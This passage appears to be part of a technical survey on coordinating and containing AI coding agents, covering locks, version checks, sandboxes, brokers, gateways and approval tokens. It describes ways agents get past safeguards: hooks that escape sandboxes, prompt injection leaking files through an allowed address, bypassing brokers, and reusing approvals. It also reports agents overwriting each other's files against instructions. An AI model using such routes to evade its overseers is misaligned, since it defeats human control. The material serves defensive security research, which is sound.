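Joshi notes that an agent can write a start-up file or hook (a script that a tool runs automatically at certain moments) inside a sandbox, and that the file may later run outside it. Some harnesses ask the user to approve a project's hooks and then store a hash of the approved settings. If that hash doesn't cover the scripts named in the settings, an agent can change a script without invalidating the approval. Madatha's program blocks all tiers from writing to several places where an operating system looks for programs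 to start.

Even plain text can have this effect when another agent reads it. GitHub protects `README.md`, the introductory page of most repositories, because agents often load it as background. But a company's coding agents may read any documentation page, and the nightly agent has to change those pages to do its job.

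## How are agents kept from overwriting each other's work?

Suppose the company with the nightly documentation agent adds a second unattended agent, which revises the documentation for each release. The registry lets both agents edit `docs/`. One night they both read the installation page. The nightly agent corrects the name of a setting and saves the page. A few minutes later the release agent, still working from the copy it read earlier, saves a version that adds a section on upgrades but has the old setting name. This erases the correction, even though both agents stayed within their permissions.

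This is a lost update. Conflict avoidance means using rules that stop concurrent writers from silently undoing or invalidating each other's changes. *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control* (Kung and Robinson, 1981) uses a standard from database research called serial equivalence, which requires changes made at the same time to leave the same result as making them one after another in some order. If *N* and *R* are the changes that the nightly agent and the release agent make to a page *p*, the acceptable results are *R*(*N*(*p*)) and *N*(*R*(*p*)). The lost update left *R*(*p*), as if the nightly agent had never run.

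The reporting table hardly needs this protection, because adding rows in either order produces the same rows. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes such changes as commuting. Edits to a page usually don't commute, so the result depends on their order.

### Separate files for each agent

The simplest rule is that no two agents write to the same file. The company could enforce this by giving each agent a separate registry entry. Instructions alone are weaker than enforcement. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* that coding agents told to stay within their own files often broke the rule and silently overwrote each other's work.

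Giving agents separate files also doesn't make their work fully independent, since a change to one file may rely on what another file contains. When Liu and colleagues had a managing agent split projects among four others, 91.4% of the tasks covered a single file, but half still showed signs of depending on other tasks. In the documentation, the release agent could rename a page while the nightly agent adds a link to it under its old name. The link would then be broken, even though neither agent touched the other's file.

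### Locks and leases

A lock gives one writer exclusive use of a file or record until the writer releases it. To prevent a lost update, an agent has to take the lock before it reads and keep it until it has written. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested shorter locks with four agents working on the same retail orders, where some tried to cancel an order while others changed its address. When each agent locked an order only for the length of a single call, the agents made 4.91 contradictory changes per run, compared with 4.97 without any lock. The agents planned between the read and the write, when none of them held the lock.

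A lock held for the whole task prevented all the contradictions, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average. The wait was short only because the test simulated planning with a brief pause. With a real model, the other agents would wait for as long as the model takes to reply. The lock also covered all orders, so agents working on different orders had to wait for each other.

Kung and Robinson's main objection to locks is that they may be necessary only in the worst case. If two programs each pick one of *n* records at random, they need a lock about once in *n* attempts, but they have to take one every time. With 200 documentation pages, they would need one about once in 200 attempts. The company's agents would need locks more often, because they don't choose pages at random and both go to the same page when a setting is renamed.

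An agent that crashes while holding a lock could block the others forever. A lease avoids this by expiring after a set time. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes the method for workstations that keep copies of files from a shared server. But a program may stall, fail to notice that its lease has expired, and carry on writing, as *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains.

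Checking the lease just before writing doesn't solve this, since the program may stall between the check and the write. The request can also get stuck on the way. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network held up messages for about 90 seconds. His solution is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time somebody takes the lease. Applied to the two agents, it works like this:

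1. The nightly agent takes the lease on the installation page and receives the number 33. It then stalls while waiting for the model provider, and the lease expires.
2. The release agent takes the lease, receives 34, and saves its changes under that number.
3. The nightly agent recovers and tries to save its page under 33. The storage refuses, because it remembers having accepted 34.

The storage has to do this check itself, because a lock service that only hands out numbers can't stop a late write. Kleppmann also wants the number to accompany every access made under the lease, which presumably includes reads. If reads didn't carry the number, a late write under 33 could arrive after the release agent had read the page but before it saved under 34. The storage would accept both writes, and the release agent would overwrite a change it had never seen.

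Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that protect data. If the company uses a lease only to keep both agents from researching the same ticket, an occasional failure wastes a little money, and the company doesn't need fencing tokens. It does need them where a failure would destroy someone's work.

### Separate working copies

Agents can also work on separate copies and combine the results later. Git supports this with worktrees, which give each agent its own folder and branch, so no agent waits for another or sees its half-finished work.

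When agents edit separate copies of a file, their changes can still conflict at the merge. A three-way merge compares both edited versions with the version they started from. It accepts a change to a line that only one side edited, and reports a conflict if both sides changed the line differently. *ATM* (Huang, 2026) cites a dataset of pull requests by AI coding agents that had a conflict rate of 27.67% across more than 107,000 simulated merges.

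Two edits to different lines can merge without any warning and still contradict each other. For example, one agent may change how a function must be called while another adds a call in the old form. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) runs a check, such as the project's tests, on the merged files before any of them reach the real folder. The system kept all edits that didn't interfere with each other, and it caught all 10 test cases with overlapping lines and all 10 in which edits to different lines together broke the program. Ten cases of each kind is a small sample, and such a check catches only what the tests cover. Documentation rarely has tests that would detect two pages giving opposite advice.

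Making the copies takes little time or disk space. Aegis OS copied a folder of 1,000 files in 6.3 milliseconds on a Mac, because a copy shares its disk space with the original until somebody changes it. The nightly agent already works on a copy when it opens a pull request, so Git would report a conflict if both agents had changed the same lines of the installation page.

### Version checks

Kung and Robinson proposed a method that needs neither locks nor a later merge. They called it optimistic because it relies on conflicts being rare. A program reads freely and prepares its changes on private copies. Before the program writes those changes to the shared data, the system checks whether another program has since changed anything it read. If so, the program starts again.

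With a version number on every page, the lost update would have gone differently.

| Step | Nightly agent | Release agent | Stored page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads version 7 | Reads version 7 | Version 7 |
| 2 | Writes, expecting 7 | | Accepts; now version 8 |
| 3 | | Writes, expecting 7 | Refuses; still version 8 |
| 4 | | Reads version 8 and adds its section again | Version 8 |
| 5 | | Writes, expecting 8 | Accepts; now version 9 |

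The final page contains both changes. As with commit-time authorization, the storage has to make the check and the change in one indivisible step.

A program may by chance fail the check repeatedly. Kung and Robinson solve this by letting it run once with all other programs locked out. Retries also take more time and computation for agents than for ordinary programs, since each one may require running the model again to work out the change.

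Checking only the page that the agent is about to change misses some conflicts. The nightly agent might write "see the upgrade guide for the new default" on the installation page just after the release agent has changed that guide. STORM, the system that Liu and colleagues published in May 2026, therefore checks every file the agent has read. It accepts a write only if

seen(*g*) = current(*g*) for every file *g* that the agent has read,

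where seen(*g*) is the version the agent read and current(*g*) is the version now stored. When STORM refuses a write, it sends back the current contents of the target file, the changes since the agent last read it, and a list of any other files that are out of date. It then briefly reserves the target file for the refused agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's attempts. Agents also leave a short comment above each block of code they change, to tell the others what it is for.

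Liu and colleagues tested STORM on Commit0-Lite, a set of 16 real Python projects with the working code removed. The agents had to write the missing code so that the projects' tests passed. The table shows the average share of tests passed per project. The figures in brackets pool the tests from all projects, which gives large projects more weight.

| Model | One agent | Separate working copies | STORM |
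|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 (20.7) | 63.8 (24.6) | 82.5 (46.2) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 75.3 (34.0) | 57.4 (16.7) | 70.5 (61.4) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.2 (26.8) | 44.0 (18.5) | 63.2 (32.3) |

STORM beat separate working copies with every model, but its advantage over a single agent is less certain. With Qwen and DeepSeek, the single agent had the better average per project, while STORM did better when the tests were pooled. This suggests that several agents help mainly on large projects, where one agent runs out of steps. STORM was also allowed far more steps. The single agent could take 100, while STORM's four coding agents could each take 80 per task, and STORM had a managing agent as well. With Sonnet, the STORM runs cost $292, compared with about $66 for the single agent, as implied by the reported cost per point.

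A further test with Sonnet provides the best evidence for the version check. Four agents averaged 65.4 when they had only written instructions to stay out of each other's files, and 82.5 with STORM. STORM's lead over separate copies was also widest in projects whose files depended heavily on each other, at 70.9% against 36.3%. It isn't clear how much the comments contributed, because Liu and colleagues don't report a test of the check without them.

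A rule this strict also blocks harmless writes, as Zheng and colleagues showed in database tests. STORM counts only files that the agent has read, which helps little if the agent starts by reading the whole documentation folder.

### Automatic merging and file claims

A conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT) stores shared data so that everyone's edits merge automatically and all copies end up identical. Online editors use CRDTs to let several people type in one document. No edit gets lost, so the installation page would keep both the corrected name and the new section.

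However, a CRDT preserves the characters each agent inserts but doesn't ensure that the merged code works. Cho and Lee (2026) point out in *AgentRoom* that if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same place, both survive and the program no longer compiles. Their system therefore also has agents claim a file before writing to it, and refuses the claim if another agent already has the file. Agents can also post messages and see what the others are doing.

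The system itself has to refuse conflicting claims. In an earlier version that relied on chat, two agents announced their claims at the same moment and neither noticed the conflict. The resulting program passed no tests. This example comes from one of only two runs, too few to estimate how often such conflicts happen.

Cho and Lee gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten minutes to build a financial ledger, and a language model scored the results from 0 to 1.

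| Arrangement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Two agents, separate copies combined at the end | 0.456 |
| One agent | 0.544 |
| Two agents, shared folder with automatic merging | 0.575 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 |
| AgentRoom with two agents | 0.669 |
| AgentRoom with three agents | 0.553 |
| AgentRoom with four agents | 0.489 |

AgentRoom's lead over separate copies is statistically significant, but separate copies were a weak baseline. When both agents had written the same file, that setup kept the later version and discarded the other, so it lost updates by design. A proper merge might have done better. The increase from 0.588 to 0.669 from adding claims and the other room tools could be due to chance, because there were so few runs.

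The clearest result is that pairs of agents in AgentRoom gave up less often than single agents. Across four tasks and three models, a single agent abandoned its work after writing little more than one file in 40 of 131 runs, compared with 5 of 94 for a pair. Part of this drop would happen without any coordination, because if each agent gave up independently 31% of the time, both would do so in roughly 9% of runs.

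Claiming a whole file is wasteful when two agents want to change different parts of it. Huang's system, ATM, works with smaller units such as a function or a single record. Agents don't write to shared files at all:

1. An agent declares what it intends to change and what the change depends on.
2. A program called the broker compares this with the other agents' declarations. It lets the changes go ahead together, combines them, puts them in order or refuses them.
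3. A separate program, the steward, applies the approved changes. It first confirms that the file still has the same hash as when the agent prepared its change.

The steward resembles the second job in GitHub's safe outputs. ATM has less evidence than STORM. Its benchmark has 20 scenarios and 42 comparisons, and Huang concludes only that the approach is feasible. The broker also relies on the declarations, so if one leaves out something the change depends on, the broker may let two conflicting changes through.

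### Holding back effects until the work is finished

Restoring an earlier version can undo an agent's edit to a page, but not an email it has sent. Trofimov and Novikov describe a travel-booking agent with a budget of €1,500 that books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, which puts the agent €100 over budget. It cancels the hotel but can't get a refund for the flight. Version checks would not have prevented the overspending, because neither booking overwrote anything.

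Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, groups an agent's steps into a transaction. It runs reversible steps, such as a refundable booking, immediately and cancels them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible steps, such as a confirmation email, until the whole transaction is ready. In the meantime, the agent receives a reply that the email is queued.

Atomix also controls the order in which transactions finish. Each has a number *e*, and each resource *r* has a marker *f*(*r*), which reaches *e* only once every earlier transaction that touches *r* has finished. A transaction can finish only when

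*f*(*r*) ≥ *e* for every resource *r* that it read or changed.

If a transaction has read something that an earlier transaction then changed, Atomix cancels the later one so that the agent can try again. In the test with retail orders, this prevented every contradictory change without the waiting that the long lock caused. A plain version check also prevented them all, but only by rejecting stale work, which happened about three times per run when a real model did the planning.

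Mohammadi and colleagues also tried to make Atomix send 500 invalid emails, from transactions that then failed. Atomix sent none of them and still delivered all 500 valid emails. A system that undoes completed steps after a failure, without delaying any of them, sent 400 of the invalid emails. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more code for each tool. Atomix's result depends on somebody labelling the tools correctly. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email tool as something other than irreversible, Atomix sent 300 of the 500 invalid emails.

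In another test, calls failed at random 30% of the time. Agents using Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks without leaving anything half-done. Agents that restored an earlier checkpoint completed 16, so Atomix showed no real advantage in recovering from failures.

When an agent takes two irreversible steps at different services, Atomix has to release them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has already happened. Trofimov and Novikov argue that no software above the tools can prevent this in general. The services themselves would have to support a preparation stage, in which each service commits to completing its step before any step is carried out. Trofimov and Novikov also examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools on public MCP servers. MCP's standard labels can mark a tool as destructive or safe to repeat, but they cannot express how several callers should share a resource.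 Whoever sets up a system like Atomix must therefore work this out for each tool.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a whole task. The agent changes a private copy of the local files, and its outgoing messages wait in an outbox. Cordon records which results each change or message came from. When the task ends, it checks all the changes and messages together against the user's request, the agent's current authority and the company's rules, then releases or discards them all. For example, if an agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarizes it and drafts a message to colleagues based on the summary, each call looks harmless, but Cordon can trace the message back to the key.

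Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all of them. Imitations of existing defences, such as output filters and sandboxes, prevented it in 14 tasks, and Cordon prevented it in all 45. The researchers built these tasks around the kinds of risk that Cordon tracks, so the result shows that the design works as intended, but it is weak evidence of how often Cordon would stop an attack that its designers had not considered.

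### Writers who ignore the rules

Most of these systems coordinate only the writers that use them. AgentRoom refuses a second claim on a file, but an agent that never asks for a claim can still write to the file. Cho and Lee allow this on purpose, because it lets one agent repair another's mistake. STORM checks only writes that go through its own file editor, and Atomix covers only calls that pass through its adapters. Zhao's guarantees for Aegis OS assume that somebody has disabled or intercepted the agent's other ways of changing files. Huang likewise assumes that nobody bypasses the steward.

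Claims and locks are adequate for an agent that makes mistakes while using its normal tools. But hostile code in a process the agent started can bypass them and write directly to the folder if the operating system allows it. Cordon tries to reject tools it can't supervise, but some changes may still happen outside its control, and it can't undo those.

A version number that the storage checks is harder to bypass. If the documentation store refuses every write that lacks the current version number, the rule applies to both agents, the developer, and a malicious script. If the store checked the number only when the caller supplied one, the script could skip the check by omitting it.

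Even a required version number stops only writers whose information is out of date. An attacker who can read the installation page can see that it is at version 8 and submit a harmful change with the correct number, which the store will accept as version 9. Honest agents must then read the harmful page before they can save their own changes. Prompt injection achieves the same result with less effort, because the agent itself fetches the correct number.

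Conflict rules also give an attacker new ways to block other agents' work. A hostile agent could claim every file, or keep making small changes to a page that all the others read, so that STORM refuses their work. If the storage accepts any number as a fencing token, someone could write with an enormous one, and the storage would then reject writes from everyone with a genuine lease. The storage therefore needs a way to verify that the lock service issued the number.

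These safeguards don't establish whether a change was authorized. Nothing else was changing the volume that the agent at PocketOS deleted, so a version check would have allowed the deletion. The company's checking program therefore has to verify both that the registry permits a change and that the page is still at the version the agent read. It should make both checks in the same step as the write, because an approval can lapse while an agent redoes its work after a refusal.

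## Where does software enforcement fail?

The company in the running example still has to decide where to run its checks. The harness could do the checking, or the operating system could do it through a sandbox. The company could also use a local broker, which is a separate program on the agent's machine that makes changes on the agent's behalf, or a gateway on another machine.

Enforcement software is usually judged against the reference monitor, which James Anderson described in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering by the programs it controls, and be small enough for people to analyse and test thoroughly. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies these criteria to agents and recommends monitors that work whether or not the model complies. It adds that a second model makes an imperfect monitor because it reads the text of the actions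 it judges, which an attacker may have influenced.

### Four places to check a change

The table shows what the company would have to trust in each place, and whether the limit would hold under the five conditions.

| | Harness | Operating-system sandbox | Local broker | Gateway on another machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company must trust | The harness, its settings and every process under the same account | The kernel, the sandbox's rules and any program that can grant exceptions | The kernel, the broker and the sandbox that stops the agent going around it | The gateway's machine and administrators, and whatever closes other routes |
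| Mistaken agent | Holds for ordinary tool calls | Holds for files and addresses | Holds | Holds for calls sent through it |
| Prompt injection | Holds for ordinary tool calls | Holds for files and addresses | Holds | Holds for calls sent through it |
| Hostile process | Fails | Holds | Holds | Holds if there is no other route |
| Compromised host | Fails | Fails | Fails | Holds for resources behind the gateway |
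| Stolen signing key | Fails | Fails | Fails | Only limits that ignore the grant still hold |

A check in the harness can read a whole tool call, including the text of a message the agent is about to send. But the check misses anything a script does after the agent starts it (*ActPlane*, 2026).

A sandbox still applies to the script, because every request to open a file or a connection goes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. However, the sandbox controls only which resources the agent can reach, so if it lets the agent contact the database, it can't distinguish adding a row from deleting a table. It also restricts only the commands that run inside it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that in Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to use it for each command. A persuasive planted instruction or a careless approval can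 therefore lead that process to run a command without the sandbox.

A local broker receives the whole request and carries it out, so it can check both the action and the resource. It needs a sandbox that leaves the agent no other way to reach files, programs or the network, and anyone who controls the kernel can also control the broker.

A gateway on another machine keeps working when an attacker takes over the agent's machine. The attacker can still send any request the agent could, but only within the registry's limits. This assumes the developer's keys are no longer on the agent's machine, since an attacker who found them could bypass the gateway and use the code host directly.

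None of the four checks can detect a stolen signing key. A gateway could at most apply limits that don't depend on the grant, such as a nightly cap on rows.

Companies may use several of these checks at once and expect one policy to have the same effect in all of them. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) tested this on his own system, which can check a call in a wrapper around the agent's tools, a coding agent's hook, a gateway for MCP servers or a proxy for web traffic. All four use the same decision program. In 1,865 comparisons, the hook, gateway and proxy produced the same decisions, reasons and records as the wrapper.

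The exception was a call containing a very large whole number, which made the hook fail before it consulted the decision program. Sessions set to fail closed refused the call but kept no record of the decision. Sessions set to fail open, which was the default, did not stop the call and only increased a counter of missing records. That default suits a person trying out new rules much better than an agent running unattended.

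### Another route to the same result

Even a perfect check on one route is of little use if the agent can get the same result by another. In *AuthorityLens*, Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in the coding agents Codex (from OpenAI), Gemini CLI (from Google) and OpenCode (open source). They listed 599 outcomes that matter for security, such as deleting a file outside the project or reading a file of credentials. For each of 13 configurations, they worked out which outcomes were possible and the smallest group of participants that could cause each one. The participants are the agent, the user and, in some modes, a second model that reviews requests.

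The table shows seven of the configurations.

| Product | Mode | Possible outcomes | Possible for the agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | User approves risky steps | 597 | 318 |
| Codex | Full Access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode | Build | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode | Plan | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI | Default | 552 | 79 |
| Gemini CLI | Yolo | 552 | 545 |
| Gemini CLI | Plan | 76 | 69 |

The names of the modes are a poor guide to these numbers. Full Access in Codex sounds as if it opens up new possibilities, but it adds only two outcomes. What changes is who has to take part. When the user approves risky steps, the agent can bring about 53% of the outcomes alone and needs the user for the other 279, so the average number of participants is

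(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 = 1.467.

Under Full Access, the agent can bring about 100% of them alone and the average falls to 1.

OpenCode's Plan mode is meant for planning work rather than doing it, and it blocks the agent's file editor. But the agent can still change files through the shell or by delegating to another agent, so Plan allows the same 537 outcomes as Build. Gemini's Plan mode removes the shell, which leaves only 76 outcomes. A company that chose "Plan" for its unattended agent would therefore strictly limit the agent in Gemini but not in OpenCode.

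Adding agents doesn't necessarily add checks. A sub-agent in Codex inherits the main agent's permissions, and OpenCode's Explore agent, meant for exploring a project, can bring about all 537 outcomes by itself. A reviewer prevents an agent from bringing about an outcome alone only if every route to that outcome requires the reviewer. When Chen and colleagues switched on Gemini's reviewing model in Yolo mode, the agent could bring about only 11 outcomes alone, though all 552 remained possible with the reviewer's approval.

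The study also shows why software that checks an agent's requests should also limit the resources the agent can reach. Codex and OpenCode both examine commands before running them, but Chen and colleagues found that each could fail to recognize some commands. In Codex, this let the agent delete files inside the project without the usual review, but the sandbox still protected files outside the project. OpenCode has no sandbox around its shell, so the agent could also delete files outside the project without the user's approval. The researchers reported these flaws to both developers in September 2026.

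These figures describe what is possible, not what agents tend to do, and they weight all outcomes equally. They also count a reviewer who approves everything as a full participant. The number of possible outcomes is a minimum, because there may be undiscovered routes.

Closing every route around software enforcement is difficult, even for a system built to do so. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) presents a gate whose guarantees hold only if every action with an outside effect waits for the gate to release it. The system can force all network traffic through the gate, but this doesn't cover a file that another program later acts on, or memory that two programs share.

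### A name approved, a different object used

A check that covers every route to a resource can still fail if it examines a name instead of the object the name refers to. For example, a check may approve a file path that leads to a forbidden file, because one file may have several paths and a path may be a link that somebody redirects after the check. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) argues that many published attacks on coding agents share this cause. The text of a command is also a name, since what the program does may depend on options and settings that the check didn't consider.

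Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), runs the agent in a sandbox whose only exit is a connection to a local broker. The broker handles a request as follows:

1. It verifies the request's signature, so that one agent can't pose as another.
2. It works out which file, program or network address the request really refers to.
3. It applies the policy to that object and allows the request, refuses it or holds it for a person.
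4. When it carries out the request, it confirms that it has reached the object it authorized.

The broker runs any program it starts in a second sandbox, which it generates from the same policy. Otherwise, an agent could ask the broker to run a harmless-looking script that opens the protected file.

In October 2026, Commey tested the system against 74 scripted attacks, assuming that the attacker already had complete control of the agent. A separate program checked whether each attack had achieved its goal, for example by looking for a stolen value in a receiving server's records. A second test measured ordinary work on 46 single operations and 7 longer workflows.

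| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person | Operations completed | Workflows completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist of tools, commands and addresses | 66 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Allowlist and command sandbox | 56 | 0 | 46 | 7 |
| Broker, agent not in a sandbox | 12 | 13 | 43 | 4 |
| Broker, agent in a sandbox | 2 | 14 | 43 | 4 |

The command sandbox helped less than one might expect because it confined only the programs that the agent started, not the agent itself, and let those programs read any file. It also did nothing about files that the developer's tools would later run outside the sandbox. The two rows for the broker show how much its protection depends on closing other routes. Without the agent's sandbox, ten more attacks succeeded, all by bypassing the broker.

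The two attacks that succeeded against the full system hid a secret in traffic to an address that the policy allowed. Commey lists this as something the system can't prevent, because the system controls where data goes but can't recognise every form the data might take.

The attacks include replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. All ten succeeded against the allowlist, and six succeeded against the allowlist with the sandbox, while ZTAC blocked seven and held three for review. These results are encouraging, but one person wrote both the system and the attacks, and the test used one small Python project on a Mac. It also used an imitation of commercial command sandboxes. Commey reports that each extension of the test suite revealed new ways for names and objects to differ.

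The protection also prevented some useful work. ZTAC stops programs from starting other programs, so a workflow that builds software this way failed. The other two failures involved setting up a Python environment and committing all changed files at once. The table's results also include help from a simulated reviewer, which approved eight requests during the 46 operations. If the agent had run unattended, up to eight more operations would have failed.

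Network addresses have the same weakness as file names. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine behind a proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses. The list included Anthropic's own service, which the product needs. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because every account on the service used the same approved address. Anthropic has since changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own token.

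Software enforcement can fail when an agent's task requires a channel that can also leak secrets. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, reproduced this conflict in a controlled test with a small open model. The agent had to send a status report to an approved service, and in some runs a planted instruction told it to send a secret there too. A sandbox without network access prevented all the observed harm, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another because it couldn't deliver reports. When Singh and Srinivasa added a program outside the sandbox to send approved requests on the agent's behalf, the service received the reports again, but it also received the secrets.

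Checking the content helped only partly. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file let every legitimate report through, but two attacks evaded it by sending only part of a line. A stricter rule accepted only the exact expected report. In a small follow-up, it stopped both attacks but also rejected two harmless reports with different formatting, until it was changed to ignore formatting differences. The company could use a rule like this for rows in the reporting table, but not for documentation, because nobody knows the correct text in advance.

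### An approval that covers more than the approver saw

Approval fatigue is one reason approvals fail. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, though many of those requests were probably harmless. Even a user who reads a prompt carefully can approve one action and have a different one run.

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) tested whether Claude Code's approvals covered only what the user had agreed to. Every run used an ordinary task and no attacker. In one scenario, the user had approved an exact command to record changes in a repository. A script in the repository ran before every such command and added a file of private notes to the changes. The command matched the approved text exactly but recorded more than the user expected.

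Wang then designed an approval token that ties each approval to a user, an agent, a session, a tool, a permitted pattern of commands and an expiry time. Replaying the recorded runs showed which ones the token would have stopped.

| What went beyond the approval | Runs without the token | Runs with the token |
|---|---|---|
| An approved test command read another file | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An approved command recorded an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
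| An approved command name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| A later session used the approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| A sub-agent used the approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

The token stops the wrong caller from using an approval, but it has almost no effect when the right caller runs the approved command and the command does something unexpected, because everything the token records is still correct. Catching this would require observing what the command does, as a sandbox does.

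Wang's rates depend on a strict reading of what an approval means. Someone who tells Claude Code to "always allow" a command may well want the approval to apply the next day, but Wang counts its use then as a failure. The scenario for later sessions was also artificial, because Wang wrote the earlier approval into the settings instead of recording a real one. Wang designed the setups for unexpected effects to produce them, so those rates don't indicate how common such effects are in normal use.

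Teams often approve a deployment by approving the file that starts it. That file may contain little more than an instruction to apply the configuration in a folder, while the files in the folder decide which permissions the deployed system gets. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, examined 5,251 changes in the history of 20 public repositories. Of these, 542 altered a file that the approved run would read, and 296 of those (54.6%) left the approved file unchanged. A check that compares only the approved file's hash with its earlier value would have missed all 296. One repository accounts for 130 of them, but the share is still 43.6% without it.

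The simplest remedy is to approve one exact version of the whole repository and run that version. This doesn't work for a standing approval, such as permission to deploy every night, because any change to the repository would end the approval. Hossen instead ties the approval to every file the run will read, so about one change in ten would require a new approval.

The hard part is listing those files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do it, and in 59 of 62 runs their records covered every necessary file. Two of the other three records were for a deployment that uses Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services. Both left out all 42 Terraform files and gave no sign that anything was missing. Hossen therefore recommends using the deployment tool's own record of its inputs or a list that people have reviewed. Neither would cover things outside the repository, such as a software package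 that the run downloads.

Commey found similar gaps in ZTAC while testing it. In one case, a reviewer approved a commit that fixed a typo, and the agent added a harmful file to the commit before using the approval. ZTAC now ties each approval to the exact content of the commit, accepts it only once and cancels it after ten minutes. The flaw was one of eight that Commey found in ZTAC's own code. Seven of them were confusions between names and objects, which is the problem ZTAC was meant to solve.

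### Can better software repair these flaws?

All these failures came from checks that were in the wrong place or covered too little, and developers can correct both problems. Commey fixed all eight flaws, Anthropic closed the upload route, and Gemini's Plan mode removes most routes at once. On this view, the faults lie in particular programs rather than in software enforcement in general.

Running a gateway on a separate machine puts the permission check out of the agent's reach. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway of this kind that holds both the policy and the necessary credentials. Users sign each message to the agent with a secret key. When the agent requests a tool call, it must identify the latest signed message, and the gateway decides whether that message's sender may make the call. An attacker who plants an instruction that appears to come from the owner can't sign it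 without the owner's key.

Kodathala gave 15 models eight scenarios in which someone without authority asks for a dangerous action. One model refused every time, while others attempted the action in more than half of the scenarios. With the gateway, no dangerous call reached a tool, but Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a policy that denied those tools to the person asking. In a more informative comparison, the gateway blocked all nine reconstructed incidents, while a version that checked the details of each call but not who was asking blocked four.

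That advantage mostly disappears for an unattended agent. No user sends the nightly documentation agent a message, so the company's launcher would have to sign the one that starts the job. Every later call would then carry the launcher's authority, including calls prompted by a planted ticket. In Kodathala's banking test, the gateway blocked all seven payments and account changes that attackers had planted, but it used a list of known payees to do so, because the user's identity was the same for legitimate and planted requests. The list also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell from 100% to 80%.

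The gateway controls only the calls that reach it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala left their built-in tools for files, commands and web access switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action and never contacted the gateway. Kodathala proposes three remedies, from weakest to strongest:

- A program checks the agent's configuration and reports any built-in tools that duplicate the gateway's.
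- The agent runs on a closed network where the gateway is the only exit.
- The gateway brokers the credentials, so the agent's machine holds none.

Brokering makes other routes to a service useless, but it doesn't protect files on the agent's own machine, since changing them requires no credential.

The results support the policy and the signed messages, but they don't show how much the separate machine adds, because Kodathala never compared the gateway with a check inside the harness on the same tasks. The case for the separate machine depends on the argument that an attacker who controls the agent's machine still can't edit the policy.

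Better software can stop many more attacks, but it still requires three kinds of trust. One is trust in the kernel. ZTAC relies on the Mac's built-in sandbox, which Commey didn't test for escapes. A virtual machine reduces this dependence without ending it. Two of the main isolation mechanisms in Claude Cowork would hold even if the agent gained full control inside the virtual machine, because the program that runs the virtual machine enforces them from outside. That program could have flaws too, although Anthropic reports that such standard components have been dependable and that the part that failed was its own custom proxy. This supports the case for software that has survived years of attacks, but is less reassuring about brokers and gateways that developers wrote this year for agents.

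Some tools will also stay outside any check. Anthropic moved local MCP servers out of Cowork's virtual machine, partly because some of them have to work with other programs on the user's computer. They now run like any other software the user installs. Even a gateway that checks every call can approve several that are harmless individually but harmful together, as Kodathala concedes.

Finally, software enforcement can't constrain whoever administers the machine it runs on. The administrator of the agent's host can switch off the harness, the sandbox and the broker. Using a gateway moves this power to the gateway's administrator, who can rewrite the policy. Each entry in the decision log contains a hash of the previous one, which makes small edits detectable, but an administrator who rewrites the entire log escapes detection unless someone has stored its latest hash elsewhere. The administrator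 could also forge the developer's instructions, because aiAuthZ verifies each user's messages with the same secret key that the user signs them with, and the log wouldn't show whether the developer or the gateway had written them.

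## What can cryptography guarantee about an agent's authority?

Digital signatures would prevent the forgery that aiAuthZ's shared secret keys allow. The developer would sign with a private key, and the gateway would check the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce signatures.

Cryptography can provide four separate guarantees about an agent's authority.

| Guarantee | Usual method | In the running example |
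|---|---|---|
| Nobody can forge a permission | A signature or message authentication code | The nightly agent can't write itself a token for the customer table |
| Nobody can widen a permission when passing it on | A chain of codes or signatures | A helper agent can't remove the limit to one table |
| A copy is useless without a key | Proof of possession | A thief who finds the token in a log file can't use it |
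| Later changes to a record are detectable | A hash chain | An administrator can't quietly alter last month's entries |

A credential may provide some of these guarantees but not others. For example, the JWTs that OAuth servers issue are hard to forge, but anyone with a copy can usually use them, and a holder who wants a narrower one has to request it from the server.

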